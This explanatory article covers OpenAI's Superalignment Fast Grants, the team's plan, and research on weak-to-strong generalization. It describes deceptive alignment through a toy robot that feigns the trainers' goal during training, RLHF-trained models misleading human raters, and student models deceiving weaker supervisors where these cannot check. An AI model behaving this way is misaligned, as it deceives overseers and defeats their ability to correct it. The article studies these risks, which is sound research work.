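# OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Research Priorities They Named

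## Why OpenAI's Superalignment team sought outside researchers

Superalignment Fast Grants was a $10 million program for research on making AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems are much smarter than people. OpenAI called this problem "superalignment", which was also the name of the team behind the program. The company announced the grants on December 14, 2023, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They were for academic labs, nonprofits, individual researchers and graduate students outside OpenAI. The team lasted from July 2023 to May 2024, three months after the application deadline.

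The call for applications was short. Most of the reasoning behind it comes from the team's earlier public statements, above all OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the July 5 post announcing the team.

### RLHF and the limits of human judgment

In 2023 the usual way to align a chatbot was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several of the chatbot's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, until its answers score well with the reward model. If people misjudge the answers, their errors carry over to the reward model and then to the chatbot.

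RLHF worked better than its developers had expected. Jan Leike, who helped develop it and later co-led the Superalignment team, described OpenAI's early tests to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2023. He said people preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 that was about a hundred times larger but trained without it. Despite these results, the team worried about RLHF's assumption that the person rating answers can tell a good one from a bad one.

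The program's announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, gives an example where the assumption fails. A superhuman model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and nobody can reliably say whether the code is safe to run. Collin Burns, a member of the team, had drawn the same contrast a few days earlier in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023). He started with a snippet that doubles the number two and outputs four, which anyone who reads code can check. When the code is too complicated for the reader to understand, she cannot tell whether the model followed her instructions or whether the program is dangerous. Asking the model to explain the code does not help much, because she cannot check the explanation either.

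Leike told Wiblin that in that situation, RLHF teaches a model to avoid the mistakes that people would find. Developers want the model to learn "don't write bugs", but the ratings are equally consistent with "don't write bugs that people find". The ratings also contain information about which bugs raters tend to miss.

Later evidence suggests that this gap appears well before models become superhuman. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. Approval rose, but correctness did not necessarily rise with it. On question answering, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a task-specific reward and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The researchers could count these errors because the tasks had known answers, which the million lines of code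 would not have. Incorrect answers misled people far less often when the model had trained on a better reward, so much of the problem comes from the quality of the training signal, which researchers can work on.

### Why good behavior in tests proves little

A harder problem than bad ratings would be a model that behaves as its trainers want only while the ratings matter, so that it can pursue a different goal later. This is called *deceptive alignment*, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a theoretical paper that explains the idea with a toy robot.

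The robot moves on a three-by-three grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its actual goal is to reach corner B in as many of its five runs as possible. The first two runs are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, the trainers' software replaces its goal with A. Nothing changes the robot after training. A robot that heads straight for B gets there once, while a robot that goes to A in both training runs keeps its goal and reaches B in the remaining three. A robot that understood this arrangement would therefore go to A throughout training, and its behavior in those two runs would look the same as that of a robot with the right goal.

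More tests of the same sort would not solve the problem, because a model of this kind passes any test that it recognizes as one. According to the paper, tests probably cannot be made indistinguishable from real use. A simulated environment differs from the real world, and a model in use may run for longer than it ever did in training. It may also encounter something that nobody could have faked during training, such as the factors of a number that was then too large to factor. A robot that could not tell training from real use would still have reason to gamble and go to B some of the time, though that would expose it in some of the training runs.

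This shows that deceptive alignment is possible in principle, but not that it is likely, a distinction the paper also makes. The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment: the model has a goal that extends beyond the next update to its parameters, it has some understanding of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. According to the paper, it is unclear when training would produce a goal that extends that far.

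Leike had doubts about the same condition. In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (Filan, 2023), he told the host, Daniel Filan, that language models begin by learning to predict the next piece of text, which is a short-term objective. Training tends to find simple functions first, and the mechanisms for pursuing a long-term plan are complicated, so he expected them to develop late, if at all. Filan replied that people write with long-term goals, as when a scientist writes papers to advance a project or a career, and that a model of their writing might learn those goals too. Leike thought this was a reasonable account of how models could come to pursue long-term goals, and he wanted to measure it.

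Wiblin also asked Leike what a model would learn if its trainers caught nine out of ten of its lies and accidentally rewarded the tenth. Some people expect it to learn a general aversion to lying, and others expect it to learn to lie only when it can get away with it. Leike said that nobody knew and that the way to find out was to run the experiment. He described his team's job as distinguishing a system that truly acts on human intent from one that only pretends to, even though the two look identical when observed.

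### The team, its compute and its plan

Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, led the new team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist. They gave themselves four years, until mid-2027, to solve what the July post calls the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. The post says superintelligence could arrive this decade. Leike described the four years to Wiblin as a compromise between not knowing how much time there would be and wanting a deadline the team might meet.

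OpenAI also pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over those four years. Leike told Filan that the phrase covered everything the company could already use or had on order. He believed the pledge was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made, and plausibly larger than all the others combined. He said a much bigger share would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could still train frontier models.

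One of Wiblin's listeners pointed out that a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute would be a shrinking share of a total that grows every year. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with other investments in alignment, and that he was fairly confident of getting more compute if the team had a good plan for using it. He added that the compute was for the alignment problem and not necessarily for his team, since another group at OpenAI might use much of it to scale up a method. The July post set no yearly schedule, so outsiders had little to check the pledge against, and whether OpenAI kept it was later disputed.

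The team's nearer goal was to build an "automated alignment researcher" of roughly human ability, rather than to align a superintelligence by hand. Leike told Wiblin that he did not know how to align one by hand and that perhaps no one alive today could. Once the team could trust the automated researcher, they would run it at great scale and have it work out how to align a somewhat more capable successor, which would then do the same for the next. Leike pictured it taking over the work task by task. If it handled 99% of the tasks, people would do only the remaining 1% and could get through about a hundred times as much research.

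The team had to establish grounds for trusting an AI system's alignment research, because a misaligned system could recommend techniques that gave more power to itself or to later systems. Making the system capable enough to do the research was not part of the team's job. The team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not very useful, but Leike expected models that could do machine learning research to arrive whatever his team did.

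Filan pressed Leike on an old objection. A system that can solve alignment has to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about misalignment, which already sounds like the dangerous kind of system. If people know how to align that system, it is unclear what is left for it to solve. Leike answered that the work splits into small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting the next experiments, and that none of these needs a long-term goal. His team could also accept a weaker but safer system, since it would not be competing with anybody's product. Above all, he held that judging research is easier than doing it. His answer depends most on that last claim, which is less secure than the others. Leike conceded to Wiblin that fake research written by humans for human reviewers has sometimes gone unexposed for decades.

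Nonetheless, he gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year before. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that stood at 15%, although that was the chance of the team succeeding within four years, which is a harder goal.

The July post divides the task of aligning the first automated researcher into three steps:

1. Develop a training method that scales, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems (*scalable oversight*) and researchers learn to control how a model extends that supervision to tasks people cannot supervise (*generalization*).
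2. Validate the resulting model with automated searches for problematic behavior and for problems in its internal computations.
3. Stress-test the whole pipeline by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the team's techniques detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

Leike insisted on keeping training and validation separate. If developers train a model on the same checks they later use to judge it, the model can become very good at passing them without being aligned more broadly.

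### Why newcomers

The team was small, with about 20 people in July 2023. Leike thought it might reach 30 by the end of the year and would probably not pass a hundred within the project's four years. OpenAI was already recruiting in its July post, which calls superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and urges successful researchers who have never worked on alignment to make the switch.

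The December call extended the invitation to people who would keep their current positions. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it especially wanted to bring new people into the field. It said the problem was solvable with a concerted effort and that there was "lots of low-hanging fruit". OpenAI put it more bluntly on the *Superalignment Fast Grants* application page, calling it "a solvable machine learning problem".

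Burns gave specific reasons why outside researchers could contribute to at least one line of work, experiments in which a weaker AI model supervises a stronger one. He told his audience that these experiments needed little compute or preparation and were closer to ordinary machine learning than any other alignment research he knew of. He also said that the central question, whether a student can outperform its teacher, was interesting even to someone with no concern for alignment, and that ideas from neighboring fields such as robustness might carry over. Leike found it puzzling how little work anyone had done on generalization from easy problems to hard ones. Since that question is important and few people have tried it, it is a reasonable place to look for easy gains.

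The claim that alignment was "solvable" had weaker support. Leike was optimistic partly because RLHF, the first alignment method anyone had seriously tried, had worked so well, and partly because researchers could now measure progress and improve on it step by step. But RLHF had proved itself on tasks that people can judge, and the team expected people to lose the ability to judge what AI systems did. Leike also told Filan that alignment was still a vague and confusing problem and that experts disagreed about the most promising directions. In 2023, the field seems to have had plenty of good experiments left to run but no known way to reach its goal.

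Outside researchers could also assess OpenAI's work more independently than new hires could. In a footnote to its July post, OpenAI said that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved. Leike accepted that his team was badly placed to audit OpenAI's systems, because it was part of OpenAI and people easily believe what they have an incentive to believe. Grant recipients would not be OpenAI employees, though they would not be fully independent either, because they would rely on its funding.

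When Filan asked what other groups could take on, Leike named theoretical work on oversight and generalization, tests for dangerous capabilities, and a fair process for deciding which values AI systems should follow. The grants covered only technical research, and the call did not list the question of whose values to align to. It put weak-to-strong generalization (Burns's subject), interpretability and scalable oversight first, followed by honesty, the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning, adversarial robustness, and evals and testbeds.

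## How the grants program worked

OpenAI took applications from December 14, 2023, the day it announced the program, until February 18, 2024. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could ask for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for the OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship, a one-year award of $150,000, with $75,000 as a stipend and $75,000 for compute and research costs. OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of the deadline.

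On the day of the announcement, Burns and his colleagues published the team's first research, on weak-to-strong generalization, so applicants could see an example of the kind of work the team had in mind. In his talk a few days earlier, Burns had promised to release the code so that outsiders could start quickly.

### What OpenAI wanted to fund

OpenAI named seven research directions in the call. It attached questions to three of them:

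- Weak-to-strong generalization: people will be weak supervisors of superhuman models, so can researchers understand and control how a strong model generalizes from weak supervision?
- Interpretability: how can researchers understand what happens inside a model, and could they use that knowledge to build, for example, a lie detector?
- Scalable oversight: how can AI systems help people evaluate what other AI systems produce on complex tasks?

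It listed the other four by name only. As researchers generally use the terms, they raise these questions:

- Honesty: does what a model says agree with what it believes? An honest model can still be wrong.
- Chain-of-thought faithfulness: does the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer reflect what actually produced the answer?
- Adversarial robustness: does a model keep behaving as intended when someone deliberately designs inputs to make it fail? A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in plain words, for instance, may comply when the same request comes inside a fictional story.
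- Evals and testbeds: how can researchers measure what a model can do or tends to do (evals), and in what controlled settings can they try out an alignment method and check whether it worked (testbeds)?

Burns's experiments are an example of a testbed because the researchers already know the answers to the tasks and can measure how well the large model did despite its supervisor's mistakes. Burns wanted outsiders to make the set-up more like the future problem and to improve the methods they tried on it.

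OpenAI also invited work in "many other research directions" and referred applicants to a separate page, "Research directions", for more detail. The three questions above come from the shorter announcement.

Much of the list follows the first two steps of the team's July plan, training and validation. OpenAI left out the third step, testing its techniques on deliberately misaligned models, and did not mention deceptive alignment.

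The call's closest references to deceptive alignment were the lie detector and the word "honesty". A lie detector would be useful against a deceptively aligned model, which would have to misrepresent its goal if asked. But it would be just as useful against a model that tells users what they want to hear, so its inclusion does not show that OpenAI was specifically asking for research on deceptive alignment.

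In a footnote to the July post, Leike and Sutskever had warned that some of their assumptions might break down in future, including the assumption that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training. In the December announcement, however, OpenAI discussed only the limits of human judgment, not the model's own aims. This may be because the announcement was short and partly aimed at newcomers, and code that is too complicated to check is easier to explain than a model that hides its goals. Researchers could still have applied to study deceptive models under interpretability or testbeds, and OpenAI may have said more about such models on the longer page.

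OpenAI had also loosened its forecast for superintelligence a little, from "this decade" in July to "within the next 10 years" in December.

### Applying

OpenAI asked applicants to describe their background, what they planned to work on, and why the work mattered for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It told them that "concrete, clear, and concise wins the day", and to keep the main application short and attach or link to anything longer. A researcher could take part in several applications, as long as the form mentioned the others.

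One blogger proposed adding a question to the application form to make applicants think more about something the blogger considered neglected. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, objected that this would turn a fast program into something like the grant process of the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency. The commenter thought the questions should help the funder find the best applicants quickly, and that extra ones are a much greater burden than they seem. A well-chosen question might have improved some newcomers' proposals, but every applicant would have had to answer it, and OpenAI would have had to read all the answers within its four weeks.

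At the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), the grants team submitted all of the university's applications and wanted them by February 9, nine days before OpenAI's deadline, according to the UTS listing *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*. UTS described the projects as lasting one to two years. If they began in spring 2024, they would finish by spring 2026, about a year before the Superalignment team's target of mid-2027.

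OpenAI also capped overhead, the charge that a university adds to a grant for buildings, administration and other shared costs. The limit was 10% of a project's direct costs, such as salaries, compute and travel. A professor with $200,000 in direct costs could therefore apply for up to $220,000. At a 50% rate, the university would have taken about $73,000 of the same $220,000 grant and left about $147,000 for the research. The cap kept more of the money in research, but some universities had to accept less than they would normally charge. OpenAI asked applicants to settle this with their institution before applying.

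OpenAI generally hoped to pay the fellowship's compute money directly to the student and not through the university, because it wanted students to decide how to use it. A student who needed more compute could apply for an ordinary grant. OpenAI offered the fellowship for one year at first and hoped to continue the program if it went well.

### From approval to payment

OpenAI first told the applicants it meant to fund that they had preliminary approval. It then confirmed some details with them, carried out due diligence (final checks before committing the money) and gave formal approval. Recipients also had to sign a grant agreement. OpenAI published a template but was willing to negotiate. It generally expected to treat its funding to universities as a gift, which usually comes with fewer conditions than a research contract. It aimed to transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval.

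If OpenAI kept to this schedule, applicants had an answer by March 17, 2024, and the successful ones had their money by about April 17, four months after the announcement and roughly a month before OpenAI dissolved the team. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI did keep to it. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) appeared on November 13, almost nine months after the deadline, but a university can publicize a grant long after receiving it.

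For projects longer than a year, OpenAI sometimes planned to pay in annual installments after a light review of progress. Applicants therefore had to divide their budget by year and give dates for their milestones.

The reporting requirements were modest. Grantees would send a brief email every quarter and a write-up at the end, which could be the papers they had written. OpenAI also expected them to publish their results or otherwise make them public, so that other researchers could use and check them. It used the words "ask" and "expect" for these terms, and how binding they were presumably depended on the agreement each recipient signed.

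OpenAI also offered grantees contact with other researchers. It would invite them to a Slack group with OpenAI's researchers and other people working on alignment, where they could exchange ideas and early results. It also planned office hours with its own researchers. This contact would probably have helped newcomers most, since they were less likely to have colleagues in the field. It depended on OpenAI's alignment researchers having time for it and staying at the company.

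### Where the $10 million came from

A few days before the announcement, Burns told his audience that OpenAI would offer $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on the weak-to-strong paper over the following year. According to a note later added to the transcript, OpenAI dropped the prizes and put the money into the Fast Grants. The two amounts add up to more than $9 million. The prize money may have been enough to bring the total to $10 million, or OpenAI may have added new money.

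The switch from prizes to grants probably helped researchers new to the field. A prize pays only after the work is finished, so entrants have to fund the work themselves and may get nothing for it, while a grant pays for salaries and compute in advance. The switch also made the money available for every direction in the call, not just weak-to-strong generalization. However, OpenAI had to choose what to fund based on proposals rather than finished work.

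It is less clear how much of the money was OpenAI's own. OpenAI described the program as a partnership with Eric Schmidt without giving his share. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team who helped set up the program, publicly thanked Schmidt for his support when it launched. The most specific claim comes from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, who wrote, without giving a source, that at least half the funding came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, and that OpenAI was publicizing and administering the program.

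OpenAI's tax filings are consistent with Schmidt having paid for half of the program in advance. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists $5,023,159 in contributions to the nonprofit that governs the company, up from $1,611 the year before. Its return for 2024 lists $4,433. The 2023 total is equal to about half of the program's budget, and OpenAI announced the program that year. But this evidence is circumstantial, because the total includes all contributions in 2023, and someone else could have given the money for another purpose.

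The nonprofit also reported making fourteen awards to thirteen American institutions in 2024 under the label "Superalignment Research Grant". They totaled $4,927,000, almost two thirds of what the nonprofit gave away that year. The label does not include the words "Fast Grants", but this is very probably the same program. The dates and subject fit, and Chris Clark, the nonprofit's treasurer and secretary, shares his name with a contributor OpenAI credited on the call.

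The nonprofit received about $5 million and paid out about $5 million in superalignment grants, only about half of the $10 million that OpenAI announced. Schmidt's share may have passed through the nonprofit while another part of OpenAI paid the rest. That would also explain why the nonprofit reported no grants to foreign organizations or individuals in 2024, although Oxford says it won a grant and OpenAI had hoped to pay part of each fellowship directly to the student. The similar totals are not enough to confirm this explanation.

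Schmidt's share of the funding, whatever its size, made little difference to how much grantees depended on OpenAI, because the company wrote the call, chose the recipients and set the terms.

### How many people applied

OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of applications. When the University of Oxford announced its award, it put the acceptance rate "below 2%", or more than 50 applications for each award. Estimating the total from this rate requires knowing how many awards OpenAI made.

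The smallest grant on offer was $100,000, so $10 million could fund at most 100 awards. An acceptance rate below 2% would then require more than 5,000 applications. This is an extreme case, because many awards were much larger. The fourteen awards that OpenAI reported for 2024 average about $352,000, and at that size $10 million would fund about 28. The lowest estimate includes only those fourteen awards and Oxford's.

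| Number of awards | Basis | Applications if the rate was below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fourteen awards reported for 2024, plus Oxford's | More than 750 |
| 28 | $10 million at an average of $352,000 | More than 1,400 |
| 100 | $10 million at the minimum of $100,000 | More than 5,000 |

All three estimates rely on the rate Oxford reported, for which it gave no source. As a winner, Oxford had some reason to emphasize how hard a grant was to get, and the rate may leave out the fellowships or count them separately. If the rate is roughly right, OpenAI had to read between about 27 and 180 applications a day to reply to everyone in four weeks. Leike had expected the whole Superalignment team to have about 30 people by then. This workload is probably why OpenAI wanted short applications.

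The reported awards were also small compared with the $2 million maximum that OpenAI advertised. They ranged from $102,000 to $950,000, and half were for $200,000 or less. Two were for exactly $150,000, the size of a fellowship, though OpenAI did not label them fellowships. Some full awards may have been larger, since the 2024 figures might include only the first installment of a grant that OpenAI was paying yearly.

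## Supervising models stronger than their supervisors

In 2023 nobody could test how well people would supervise a broadly superhuman model, because no such model existed. In their paper on weak-to-strong generalization, Burns and eleven colleagues instead used a small language model, in place of people, to supervise a large one, in place of the superhuman model.

A large model that learns from a small model's answers might only learn to repeat the small model's mistakes. The team hoped it would do better because of pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, has probably also learned to represent whether code does what the user asked for. If so, the supervisor's labels, even with their mistakes, only have to bring out an ability the model already has rather than teach it the task.

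### The experiment

The researchers started with questions whose answers they knew and went through four steps:

1. Train a small model on half of the questions, with the true answers. Its score on separate test questions is the *weak* performance.
2. Have the small model label the other half. Some of its labels are wrong.
3. Fine-tune a large model on those labels (that is, train it further) without showing it any true answers. Its test score is the *weak-to-strong* performance.
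4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true answers. Its test score is the *ceiling*, the best that anyone could expect from the large model on this task.

The team summed up the outcome in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model answers 60% of the test questions correctly, and the large model answers 81% correctly when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on the true answers. Training on the labels recovers 21 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, so the PGR is 21/30, or 0.7. The PGR is 0 if training on the labels makes the large model no better than the small one, and 1 if it works as well as training on the true answers.

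A student with a high PGR can still make many errors. In this example the student gets 19% of the questions wrong, almost twice as many as the ceiling model. PGR also doesn't indicate which questions those are, and errors would do more harm where the supervisor cannot spot them. Calculating PGR requires the true answers, so researchers can use it to compare methods on practice problems but not to confirm that a method worked on questions beyond human ability.

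All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The team tried three kinds of task. The first used 22 standard language datasets, on topics from ethics to common sense, which the team turned into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the models read the moves of a game and had to find the best next move. The team used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 for the test. The third was reward modeling for RLHF, using OpenAI's own data from training ChatGPT.

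### What the large models recovered

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but how much of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Best improvement the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, with a confidence loss |
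| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs close in size | Clearly higher with intermediate models, especially for large students |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | About 30–40%, partly by using true answers to decide when to stop training |

Reward modeling is the task closest to real alignment work, and it had the worst results. Burns and his colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Their open questions included why reward modeling went so much worse than the language tasks.

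In the chess experiments, larger students recovered less of the gap for a given supervisor. The appendix to Burns's paper reports that some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The models had already been pretrained on many chess games, and poor labels apparently made them play worse.

The team also tested *bootstrapping*, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one still. The Superalignment team's plan for an automated alignment researcher followed the same pattern. In chess, using two intermediate models improved the results, especially for the largest students. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. These results are weak support for a plan that relies on many such steps, although the plan also gives each generation time to develop better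 methods.

One problem is that the student can learn its supervisor's labels too well. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, all within the first pass through the data. With unlimited data and plain training, the student would copy its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, likewise wrote in a blog post that the method depends on the student not predicting its training labels too well.

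The team measured how much this reduced accuracy by stopping each run at its best point, which they could identify only by checking the true answers. PGR was higher at that point than at the end of training, by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modeling. This method can't be used on a task without known answers, but it shows that a better rule for when to stop could improve performance.

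For reward modeling, first training the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred, also raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. In preliminary trials, many standard remedies for bad labels failed, including rephrasing the questions and stronger regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but no longer helped once 70% to 80% were.

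### Letting the student disagree

The largest improvement came from an *auxiliary confidence loss*. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student's predictions toward the weak labels, including the wrong ones. The added loss also pushes the student toward its own current answer, which has the same effect as training it on a blended label:

blended label = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

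Suppose the small model gives a 30% probability that an answer is correct and the student gives 80%. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student down toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the highest value the team used for its largest students, and the student's 80% rounded to 1, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which is close to the student's original estimate. The team began with α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so the student learned what the task was before its own answers affected the labels. They also set the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of each batch rounded to 1. That suited their datasets, in which half of the answers were correct, but it would be hard to adapt to open-ended tasks.

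With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's announcement described the result as GPT-4 performing somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when supervised by a model at about the level of GPT-2. The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

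The confidence loss worked mainly by reducing how often the student copied its supervisor's mistakes. At its strongest setting, three quarters of the training target comes from the student. This helps if the student's confident answers reflect what it knows about the task, as they apparently did on these benchmarks. If a model had a goal of its own, the same loss could reinforce whatever answers it was already inclined to give.

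### Where the analogy with people breaks down

Burns and his colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic.

Future models may find it easier to imitate their supervisors' errors than the models in these experiments did. A model trained on a great deal of human writing is good at predicting what people will say, so under human supervision it could learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the best answer it can produce. The large models in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models. Larger student models agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. That is encouraging, but it may depend on the kind of mistakes small models make and not apply to human mistakes. The team suggested checking this by having third-graders supervise the strongest models available.

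The other reason is that the pretraining data may already have contained what the student had to recover. People have written about most of the subjects in the language datasets, and versions of some questions may have appeared online. For the largest models, a prompt with five solved examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning, so much of this ability was easy to elicit. No one has written down superhuman knowledge, so a model would have to acquire it in some other way, and it might be harder to elicit. As a partial check, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise image models pretrained without labels. These students also did much better than their supervisor, so the effect does not depend entirely on having seen similar answers before.

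Human supervisors will probably also label easy questions well and hard questions poorly. The team studied an extreme version of this, in which the student saw only easy questions, all with correct answers. In chess, models trained on easy puzzles improved on the test as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. On a selection of language tasks, training on only the easiest 30% of examples worked very well. These mixed results leave it unclear how far training on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

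### When disagreement means improvement

Knowing why students outperform their supervisors would help in judging whether they will continue to do so. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, a student's improvement over its supervisor is at least as large as the disagreement between the two models.

They considered tasks in which a model predicts a number, and measured error as the average squared difference from the true value. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels it trained on. Their result is:

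student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

A small example shows where the improvement comes from. Two identical houses are each worth $100,000, but the supervisor values one at $130,000 and the other at $90,000. In thousands of dollars, its errors are 30 and 10, so its average squared error is (900 + 100)/2 = 500. The student learned in pretraining to recognize that the houses are the same, so it can only give them the same price. The price that best fits the two labels is their average, $110,000. This differs from each label by 20, so the squared misfit is 400. It differs from the true price by 10, so the student's squared error is 100, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit (500 − 400).

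The student improved on the supervisor because it could not reproduce the difference between the two labels, and that difference was entirely error. It still priced too high because it could reproduce the supervisor's tendency to do so. If the supervisor had valued both houses at $120,000, the student would have done the same, with no misfit and no improvement.

The general proof is geometric. Training picks the function closest to the weak labels from all those the student can express. The student can also express the true function. Under the right conditions, the lines from the student's trained function to the weak labels and to the true function meet at a right angle or wider. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance between the weak labels and the true function is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the trained function to each of them.

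The proof depends on these assumptions:

- The task is to predict numbers with squared error. Classification is not included.
- The student can express the true function exactly.
- The functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two of them, however weighted, is also available. This holds if developers train only the last linear layer of a network, but usually not if they train all of it.
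- Training finds the best possible fit to the weak labels, as if the data were unlimited.

The supervisor can be any function. In a second theorem, Charikar and colleagues allowed for limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth. The same inequality then holds with extra error terms, which shrink as the student's representations improve and its training set grows.

These extra terms mattered in tests on real data, including a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fats. Under the simple formula, the student's error should be no higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit, but it was higher with all eight supervisors of different sizes. With the best supervisor, the limit was 0.90 and the student's actual error was 1.07. The formula was still useful for choosing among students, because the one with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error.

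Researchers can calculate misfit without true answers, but it shows only that two models disagree, not which is right. When Charikar and colleagues let the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student *lost*. The same thing happened when they gave both networks very little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse representations than the smaller one. People supervising a superhuman model would see that it disagreed with them, but would need some other reason to believe its representations were better than theirs.

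The theorem also helps identify which human errors to worry about. A student model should avoid many random errors because they are hard to reproduce, but a consistent human bias is much easier for a capable model to represent and therefore to learn.

In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to classification, the kind of task in most of Burns's experiments. They also weakened the convexity assumption by studying students that combine several strong models, which introduces an error term that approaches zero as the number of models grows.

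### Where the remaining mistakes fall

A student could still perform well wherever its supervisor can check and badly elsewhere. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) called this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment* and looked for it in experiments modeled on Burns's.

The researchers had a small model teach a larger one, the student, to pick the less harmful of two chatbot replies. They then added a second training objective that conflicted with the first. In one version, training rewarded the student for choosing the harmful reply whenever it was already leaning toward that choice. In a more realistic version, the student also trained on 4,000 examples of helpful replies, since helpfulness sometimes conflicts with harmlessness. The researchers expected the student to lose some accuracy on harmlessness and wanted to know where.

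To find out, they sorted the test questions by what each model knew. A model counted as knowing an answer if, after training on true labels, it gave the correct choice a probability of at least 75%. The *deception score* is the share of the newly lost answers that the strong model knew and the weak model did not. If the second objective made the student lose 100 correct answers, and only the strong model knew 30 of them, the score would be 0.3.

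In the reward modeling experiments, all scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. Scores rose as the gap between the two models widened. The pattern was similar when the student was trained only on which reply the supervisor preferred, not on its confidence.

Some of this increase is automatic, because a more capable student knows the answers to more questions that its supervisor can't answer. Yang and colleagues checked this with one of their supervisor models and found that the deception score grew faster than the share of such questions. They inferred that stronger models are more prone to deceive weaker ones.

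The evidence does not fully support that inference. Where the supervisor does not know the answer, its labels are low-confidence or wrong, so they probably only weakly train the student toward the right choice. A competing objective would then override them most easily on those questions, even if the student represented nothing about its supervisor. Yang and colleagues also tried training only on labels that were correct and confident, and the scores did not fall. They took this as a sign that the student has some deeper mechanism for detecting what its supervisor knows. But removing the uncertain labels also leaves the student with no direct guidance on the hard questions, so weak guidance could explain this result too. Researchers could test for deception more directly by training a student to have a known hidden goal.

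The finding matters even if no deception was involved, because a supervisor who checks the student's work on questions she understands will overestimate how well it does on the rest, and the overestimate will grow as the student becomes more capable. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model consistently lowered the deception scores, perhaps because the intermediate model could correctly answer some questions that the original supervisor could not, but it did not reduce them to zero.

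Researchers were still working on the theory in May 2026, when *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* appeared. The first cites follow-up work on image models, reasoning, and data that differ from the training data, so Burns was right that the topic would interest people outside OpenAI. But the proofs by Charikar, Mulgund and Pabbaraju concern average error and guarantee nothing about a student that deliberately treats unsupervised questions differently.

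### Giving the supervisor better tools

With weak-to-strong methods, researchers try to get good behavior from a stronger model despite its supervisor's mistakes. With scalable oversight, they try to reduce those mistakes by giving the supervisor AI assistance.

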